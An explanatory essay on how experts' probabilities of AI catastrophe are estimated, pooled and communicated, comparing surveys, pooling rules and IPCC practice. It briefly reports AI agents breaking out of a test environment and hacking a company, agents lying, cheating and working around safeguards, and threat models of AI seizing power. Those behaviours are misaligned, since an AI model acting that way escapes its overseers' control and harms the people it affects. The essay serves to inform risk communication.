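# Should AI risk researchers communicate central estimates or worst-case tails?

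## What experts say about the chance of an AI catastrophe

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and their published guesses run from almost zero to near certainty. They also disagree about what to tell the people who must act on those guesses. Some would report a central estimate, meaning the median or mean of a group of experts' answers. Some would start with the worst case, a severe outcome that nobody can rule out on present evidence, with or without a probability. Others would publish the whole range of opinion, and a few would give no probability at all because they think nobody knows enough to justify one.

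Climate scientists have also argued for decades over whether to communicate central estimates or worst cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability in its reports. Critics have accused the reports both of playing down the worst outcomes and of exaggerating the danger.

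### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Anthropic tries to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Coxon added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This claim describes what his colleagues think is possible, without giving a probability. His thread had more than 170 million views within days (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just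 make mathematicians obsolete?*).

Less than two hours later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post alongside replies from other researchers. In one reply, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace terrifying but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

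Maxwell (2026) explained in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low, and that his figure of more than 10% concerns future systems without proper safeguards. The headline omits "more than" and the condition about safeguards.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit when he published his estimates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years, so he must expect the yearly risk to rise. He argued that AI systems may soon do all AI research themselves, and that their abilities could then increase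 sharply within months. He also argued that because developers train these systems to collect as much reward as they can, the systems may come to undermine human control. He said the numbers express his subjective beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and don't come from a model that yields precise or stable values.

In November, Christiano discussed the subject again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised one part of his view as a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned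 this remark into a point estimate.

It's hard to say whether Christiano's estimate more than doubled in ten weeks. His November remark that it was closer to 10% than to 1% is consistent with his September number of 4%, which is already closer to 10% in ratio terms. Some rise is likely, because he cited developments that had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But he was only choosing between two orders of magnitude, so his remark doesn't show how large the rise was.

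Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" in one of the video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story of 29 September, gives no time frame for his estimate.

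Geoffrey Irving took part in the same project and told Reuters that he and the rest of the field had a duty to be direct. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and now holds that post at the nonprofit Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gave a far higher estimate, about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He expects human actions over the next two to ten years to settle the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He does not claim the 50% is precise. It reflects his view that several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course.

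Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Four weeks earlier, he had said 10% to 20% on CNN, and said in the same interview that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists his figure alongside others. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, agrees with Hinton that any figure is a wild guess, but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

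Some experts object to the predictions altogether. Klainerman, a mathematician, calls forecasts that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that nobody has shown an AI system that can keep improving itself without people directing the work, and that those who predict an intelligence explosion should explain how one would happen.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Newspapers and researchers call these numbers p(doom), short for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people count only the death of every human, while others, as Scribner notes, include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A few writers say which they mean. In the opening paragraph of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, for example, Gowers (2026) restricts the term "x-risk" to extinction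 by AI.

Extinction is the narrowest of these terms. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their own future, for instance if AI systems hold all the real power. Catastrophe is the loosest term and needs a threshold before anyone can give it a probability. In its 2022 tournament on the largest risks to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and as a catastrophe if at least a tenth of humanity died within five years.

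The tournament shows how much estimates depend on the event being forecast, because the same people judged both catastrophe and extinction. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. In each group, the median estimate for extinction was at most a quarter of the one for catastrophe.

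This follows from elementary probability. If humanity is extinct, humanity has also lost control of its future, so for any one person

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{extinction or disempowerment}).$$

Deadlines work the same way: the chance of something by 2030 cannot exceed the chance of the same thing by 2100, or ever. Conditions can shift a figure just as far. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving this year, that AI could take over only if it arrives, and that takeover would then be 30% likely. Their overall probability of takeover this year is

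$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 30\% = 10\%.$$

That person can truthfully tell one journalist 30% and another 10%, provided both journalists print the condition.

Christiano's 15% and Irving's 50% don't show that Irving is three times as worried, because the two figures estimate different things. Christiano's is the chance of an irreversible loss of control within three years, after which, he writes, most people could die. Irving's is the chance that everyone dies, with no time limit. The same person could hold both estimates without contradiction. Hubinger's figure is different again, covering the death of all humans within ten years. Many websites rank these people by p(doom), but the rankings mostly reflect differences in the questions they chose to answer.

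### What the surveys and the tournament found

Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking many people the same question. The best-known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% by its own count. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent was randomly assigned one of several versions of the question about extinction, one of which set a limit of a hundred years. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%, though critics have disputed the wording and raised concerns about who chose to reply.

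The plainest version of the question asked researchers for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. Both averages summarise the answers correctly, but the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

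| Who answered, and when | Event and deadline | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | – | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% | – | – |
| "Sceptics", 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.1% | – | – |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 25% | – | – |
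| 1,321 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% | Middle half: 14% to 50%; all answers: 5% to 95% |

The "sceptics" and the "concerned" come from a follow-up to the tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute picked people from opposite ends of the dispute and had them read each other's arguments and debate for weeks. The groups' median estimates started 250-fold apart. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%, still a gap of more than 150-fold. Lack of exposure to the other side's arguments is therefore a poor explanation for most of the disagreement.

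The most recent row needs the most care. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and neighbouring fields, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but one explained that most of their probability came from downstream effects, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another did not count any future in which human preferences still have a major influence. Nine of the 59 answered 70% or higher, though most of the group had already decided that the danger was serious enough to devote their careers to it.

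The table shows how much groups of informed people disagreed at each date. The rise from 3% in 2022 to 25% in 2026 doesn't establish that experts grew more worried, because the people and the questions also changed.

The older rows are also out of date. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 answered almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of those researchers would surely give a different number today, but nobody knows which way the median would move. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and announced that the results were coming soon. When Kauk compared human answers with those of AI systems in November 2026, he still used the 2023 round as the human benchmark.

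Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold this policy view whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, so we cannot infer from the result how likely they think a catastrophe is.

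### When a minister asks for "the number"

Small differences in these figures matter if taken at face value. Gowers relays an argument from Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman argues that lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By that arithmetic, even the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify a large effort. But a government that put the risk at 25% would probably write different laws from one that put it at 0.38%.

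*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and that this would be a reasonable number. It also quotes him from April 2024, when he put the risk "of the existential threat" above 50%. The two statements may describe different events over different periods, in which case they are compatible. But a minister who heard only the first would have a very different idea of what Hinton believes from one who heard only the second.

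A researcher in that position can choose from several accurate answers, and the minister will probably repeat the chosen one in the next meeting. The median answer from the largest group is about 5%, but it is three years old and has no deadline. The mean of the same answers is about 16%. The safety leaders' 25% is more recent, but it comes from a much narrower group and covers causes other than AI. The researcher could instead say that the 2023 answers range from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% of them between 0% and 70%, and let the minister decide how to use that range. Or the researcher could decline to give a number, describe how people might lose control of an AI system, and say that nobody can at present rule it out.

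## What "central estimate" and "worst case" mean for a yes-or-no event

Sea level is a quantity. In an invented example, a glaciologist expects it to rise by about 60 centimetres this century, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than a metre. The 60 centimetres is a central estimate, and the metre marks the start of the tail. Both are heights, so an engineer can build a sea wall for either, or for something in between.

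Extinction either happens or doesn't, so the usual ways of finding a middle outcome give odd results. If extinction counts as 1 and survival as 0, and a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 30%, the mean outcome is 0.3, which is just the probability again. The median outcome is 0, as it is for any probability below 50%, so the researcher could truthfully report a median outcome in which humanity survives. People who ask for a central estimate of AI risk instead want the middle of the probabilities that different people have given, which is a summary of opinion.

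### Three things people call the tail

AI's possible effects on the world range in severity from mild disruption to extinction. The most severe outcomes are the tail, and p(doom) is the probability that one of them happens. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% are both estimates of this probability.

The tail of experts' probabilities instead consists of the experts' highest answers, including those of the nine safety leaders who answered 70% or more. An expert in this tail usually thinks catastrophe is likely.

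People can describe a worst case without giving its probability, and they often do so by telling a story about how things go wrong. Coxon's remark that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes a worst case this way, without a probability, since "could" is compatible with both a one-in-a-million chance and a nine-in-ten chance.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability of an AI catastrophe and for a 90% interval around it. At the maximum reasoning setting, the probability was about the same as at medium, but the top of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher. Kauk describes this as acknowledging more "tail risk", but the tail here is the upper end of a model's uncertainty about its own estimate.

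The distinction matters most for someone like Irving, whose own best guess at the chance of extinction is 50%. That is high compared with most other experts' estimates, but an outcome he considers as likely as not isn't in the tail of his own distribution. Telling him to stick to central estimates could mean asking for his own, which he has already given, or asking him to report the median of his colleagues' answers, which is other people's opinion. A critic can argue that 50% is far too high, but can't fairly accuse Irving of publicising an unlikely worst case in place of his real view.

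Hubinger, by contrast, puts the chance of extinction within the decade at "more than 10%." If his estimate is well below 50%, he thinks extinction in that period is unlikely, and his number is a central estimate of the probability of a tail outcome. The advice to choose between central estimates and tails therefore makes little sense for him.

### Three ways to find the middle

Suppose $n$ experts give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The median is the middle answer when we put them in order, or the halfway point between the two middle answers if $n$ is even. The arithmetic mean is

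$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. We convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together and take the $n$th root, and then convert the result back to a probability:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \hat o = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\hat o}{1+\hat o}.$$

Statisticians also call this logarithmic pooling because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%. In an arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the first step counts a tenth as much as the second.

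Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.2%. The geometric mean of their odds (1:999, 1:99, 1:19, 1:4 and 7:3) is about 0.050, which converts to a probability of 4.8%. The table also shows how these results change if the most worried expert leaves, or if the least worried one becomes a thousand times more confident.

| Experts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
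|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5% | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Without the expert who says 70% | 3% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| With 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 5% | 1.2% | 19.2% |

The expert who answered 70% contributes 14 of the 19.2 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, much as a worried minority raised the mean in the 2023 survey. Very low answers hardly affect the arithmetic mean, but they can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so the expert at 70% could move to 99% without changing it.

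If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds is 0% even if everyone else says 50%, and if another expert answers 100%, the mean is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) allows geometric pooling only among people who give every possibility some probability. The 2023 survey includes answers of both 0% and 100%, so anyone calculating its geometric mean of odds must first alter the data.

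### When each rule is defensible

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if "Cambridge" means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability is 55%. By the same reasoning, if you believe that one of the five experts has roughly the right picture of AI but have no idea which, your probability of catastrophe should be 19.2%.

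Dietrich and List are more critical of averaging. They think it can be fair, because it can give every expert an equal say, but that it doesn't combine the experts' evidence properly. For a panel whose members have shared all their information and differ only in how they interpret it, they favour geometric pooling. One reason is that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose two experts say 1% and 50%, and then something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. If each expert updates first, they reach about 9% and 91%, with a mean of 50%. If we average first, we get 25.5%, which updates to 77%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 50% in either order.

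The answer to this objection is that the news should also change how far we trust each expert, because the expert who said 50% thought it more likely than the expert who said 1% did. If we give that expert proportionally more weight, the result is 77% whether we average before or after updating. So averaging uses the evidence properly if exactly one expert is right, and Dietrich and List's verdict looks too harsh for that case.

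The correct pooled probability can lie outside the range of the experts' own answers. Suppose two people start from even odds, collect independent evidence, and both arrive at 80%. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, and Tammet and colleagues show that the correct probability is 94%. The rule is to multiply the odds and then correct for the shared starting point, so that it counts only once. For the five experts, the result depends heavily on that starting point. If they all started from 5%, the pooled probability is 3.9%, but if they all started from 1%, it is 97%. It would be a mistake to use the rule here, because nobody knows what shared starting point to assume, and AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same systems, so their evidence is far from independent.

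The strongest complaint against the geometric mean of odds is that it can give inconsistent answers to related questions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts who consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. We can rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, but then the probability of an event depends on which other events we asked about.

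In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Logarithmic pooling with rescaling gives the first outcome 75%, but only 68% if the other two outcomes are merged into one. The arithmetic mean is 67.5% in both cases. Under logarithmic pooling, a survey that offered "extinction", "disempowerment" and "neither" could therefore produce a different chance of extinction from one that asked about extinction alone, even if no respondent changed their mind.

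Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* point out that in practice, on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the geometric mean of odds have both outperformed the arithmetic mean of probabilities. This is evidence against averaging probabilities, but it comes from questions whose answers people eventually learned, and nobody will ever score a large set of extinction forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the arithmetic and geometric methods are each the best by some natural standard, so theory doesn't settle which one to use either.

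The median is the most sensible choice if we suspect that a few answers are mistakes. One commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate from the length of the sequence and give tiny numbers, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The two sets of numbers are the same, so we would have to look at the reasoning of the expert who says 70% to decide whether to believe it.

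### Froolow's chain of uncertain steps

In 2022 the health economist Froolow argued that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk because they neglect their own uncertainty. He adapted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of an AI catastrophe to assume that someone builds advanced AI. The steps include alignment being hard, AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and those systems disempowering humanity. A catastrophe requires all six steps, so the overall risk is the product of six conditional probabilities.

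If each of six steps has a 60% chance, the overall risk is 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the risk to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%. One very low probability can therefore nearly eliminate the risk, and no single high probability can make up for it. Froolow concluded that if we are very unsure about each step, we should expect low-risk worlds to be common.

To test this, he surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a regular topic, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one answer to every step from the survey, usually drawing on different people, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow treated them as possible worlds and said we probably live in one where the risk is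 below 3%. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the artificial forecasts. Their arithmetic mean is about 9.6%, six times as high, so the low headline figure depends heavily on the pooling rule. Because the simulation draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so we can also calculate the arithmetic mean directly from Froolow's data, which gives 9.7%. The order of operations matters for the geometric mean of odds. Pooling each step and then multiplying gives 18.7%, but multiplying first and then pooling gives 1.6%. Froolow attributed this drop to taking uncertainty seriously, and it does require uncertainty, since the two orders would give the same result if all the respondents agreed. But it also depends on the pooling rule, since the arithmetic mean takes in the same uncertainty and stays near 10%.

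Mixing different people's answers also assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. If an optimist gives each of the six steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%, their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from the two people, the mean falls to 2.6%. The effect was smaller but still large in Froolow's survey, where keeping each respondent's six answers together gives an arithmetic mean of about 17% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%.

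His headline figure is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

Some critics dispute the chain itself because they think there are many routes to catastrophe and that survival requires a series of successes. If we applied Froolow's method to a chain of steps needed for survival, one low answer could bring the chance of survival close to zero, and high-risk worlds would be common.

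### One decision, or research first

Suppose we accept Froolow's 5,000 forecasts as a fair picture of the worlds we might be in. The probability of catastrophe is then each world's risk, weighted by the chance that we live in that world:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(\text{world } i) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{world } i).$$

This is an arithmetic mean. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to it, which is more than 1.6%. An insurer who priced cover based on 1.6% should expect to lose money. When readers raised this objection, Froolow agreed that whether his argument should change anyone's betting odds depends on the choice of mean. He kept a weak preference for the geometric mean, but said his main point was the spread.

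The spread makes no difference to a single decision that we must make now. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, so the mean is 10%. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, leaving aside arguments that extinction is too bad to measure this way, and suppose a pause in AI development removes the risk but causes a loss of 6 units. The expected loss without a pause is 10 units, the same as if we knew the risk was 10%, so we should pause. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds, which gives a risk of 4.6%, would expect to lose only 4.6 units without a pause and would wrongly decide against it.

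The spread matters if we can find out through research which world we are in before we have to decide. If we learn that the risk is 19%, we pause and lose 6 units. If we learn that it is 1%, we carry on and accept an expected loss of 1 unit. The average loss is 3.5 units, compared with 6 for pausing without doing the research, so the research is worth up to 2.5 units. If we already knew that the risk was 10%, the research would be worth nothing. Froolow is right about this, and he recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. In his survey, the most useful question for telling them apart was whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over.

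The spread also matters when a danger recurs. Suppose the annual risk is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability, and stays the same every year. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then about 49%. Using the mean of 10% for every year would give 65%. The mean is right for the first year, but each year we survive makes it more likely that the risk is 1%, so the estimate for later years should be lower than 10%.

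All of this assumes that the spread reflects facts that research could uncover, and we can't tell from survey answers whether it does. One person might say 50% because they think the outcome depends on events in 2040 that nobody can foresee. Another might say 50% because they think alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Research could help the second person a great deal and the first hardly at all. But if Irving is right that the basic disputes won't be settled in time, we will have to decide using the mean.

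## The case for reporting central estimates and points of agreement

A minister who hears one expert put the risk from AI at 0.1% and another at 70% can't check their reasoning herself, and may believe whoever is more persuasive. Some researchers would therefore give her the middle of expert opinion, or only the claims that nearly all experts accept. This approach can appeal even to people who think AI is dangerous.

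### Why scientists ignore good evidence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and is very concerned about existential risk from AI. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court of law. A court makes jurors ignore rumours about where the defendant was, even though rumours are often true. Scientists also have strict rules about what counts as evidence, so science finds the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some individuals have. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but Cotra reckons scientists took about another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

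In return, people who started with different beliefs can end up agreeing. Bayes' rule shows how:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

Suppose one person gives a claim a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves them to 1% and 91%, so they still disagree. Evidence that is a million times as likely moves both to at least 99.9%. Scientists try to build up evidence this strong so that nobody has to settle whose starting point was right. Their rules also guard against bias and conflicts of interest. Anyone can check whether a researcher registered an experiment's plan in advance, which is much easier than checking whether the researcher is honest.

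Cotra also worries that relaxing these standards would be much more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. A government that acted on Irving's 50% because he is a serious person would find it harder to turn away the next serious person with an alarming number and no proof. In 2024, the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra strongly disagrees with the newsletter about the danger, but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who share her fears about AI.

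Yet she thinks there is a serious chance that these same norms will get us killed, because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, METR reported a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than do their normal tasks without AI.

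Cotra is still hopeful that scientists can agree in time. People no longer debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. The public has seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She doesn't expect the evidence to become as strong as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer, but she thinks researchers might reach a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards. Rapid progress could even help, since each new model gives them more to study. She doesn't say how likely such a consensus is, though a reader asked.

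Her hope is most plausible for claims about present systems. Examples of agents cheating can convince nearly everyone that agents cheat, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would seize power, which is what most of the disagreement over p(doom) is about. Her argument favours reporting established findings, so it doesn't directly support publishing a median p(doom), which would fail the same test of evidence as the guesses it summarises.

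### Trust and the loudest voice

Defenders of caution also argue that scientists who claim only what they can support will have less to take back. The IPCC learned this from its 2007 assessment, in which one paragraph of a 938-page volume gave a poorly supported date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Its leaders publicly expressed regret in January 2010. *Aspiring to consensus* (2025), by IPCC chair Jim Skea, lists the changes the organization made to its procedures, governance, conflict-of-interest policy and communications after an outside review. One bad paragraph clearly caused a great deal of trouble, but it doesn't follow that the public trusts restrained scientists more. Psychologists have tested that separately in experiments on consensus messaging (telling people what share of experts agree).

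Skea's slides also show how the IPCC's language grew stronger over time. In 1995 it wrote that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By its sixth assessment, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". A defender of caution would say that "unequivocal" is more credible because the IPCC didn't use it about human influence in 1995.

The argument for the median is that experts can't move it much by giving more extreme numbers to get attention. But whoever chooses the panel can still change the median. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and the safety leaders polled in 2026 gave a median of 25%, so an official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the group.

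### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC has teams of authors assess what other scientists have published, and does no research of its own. Governments and organisations nominate the authors, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. The IPCC's bureau then chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries.

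An IPCC (2024) fact sheet describes the stages of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft of a report. The authors then revise it and draft a short summary for policymakers, and both experts and governments comment on the two documents. Review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The sixth assessment drew 206,478 comments, and the IPCC publishes a written reply to each comment on the first two drafts.

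Governments then meet to approve the summary line by line. Authors attend, and Bommasani writes that they can veto changes that misrepresent the science. According to another IPCC (2024) fact sheet, governments accept the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, without negotiating its text line by line.

The IPCC works by consensus and never averages its authors' opinions. Its principles require members to make every effort to agree and, where they fail, to explain their differing views and record them on request. In 2007, for instance, Austria said in a footnote that it could not agree with a sentence on how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. Skea adds that lead authors must record any scientifically valid view they can't reconcile with the consensus.

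A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, quotes two former IPCC officials who credit the approval sessions with "broadly shared ownership" of climate science. Governments can also use the sessions to weaken the text. In one case relayed by EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the sixth assessment's final summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

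Consensus among governments can also be slow. In October 2026, they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish the IPCC's seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts that Skea had warned that the reports would be ready for the United Nations' 2028 review of climate action only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 and again put off setting the dates. If an AI assessment took this long, most of its evidence would be about obsolete systems.

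### What "very unlikely" means in an IPCC report

IPCC authors express uncertainty in calibrated language, meaning words tied to fixed ranges of probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
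| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance fits all three of the lowest categories.

Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, after judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence differs from probability, so an author can have high confidence that an event is unlikely if many independent studies support that conclusion.

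If we apply the probability scale to AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes "exceptionally unlikely", Irving's 50% becomes "about as likely as not" and Yampolskiy's 99.99% becomes "virtually certain". The 2023 researchers' median of 5% becomes "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring even though the outcome is everyone's death or permanent disempowerment. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that readers may interpret these words differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. They also suggested giving the probability that an outcome will happen and the probability that it won't, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

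But the IPCC's rules would probably not allow any of these labels for AI extinction. Under those rules, authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If the underlying processes are poorly known, they should describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", and explain what the outcome depends on, without stating a level of confidence. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. So the IPCC is a poor precedent for publishing a median p(doom) as though it were a finding.

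Mastrandrea and colleagues also encouraged authors to report the tails of the distribution of outcomes, because an unlikely event can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. Their guidance is therefore not a precedent for leaving out the extremes. They warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggested that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses the question.

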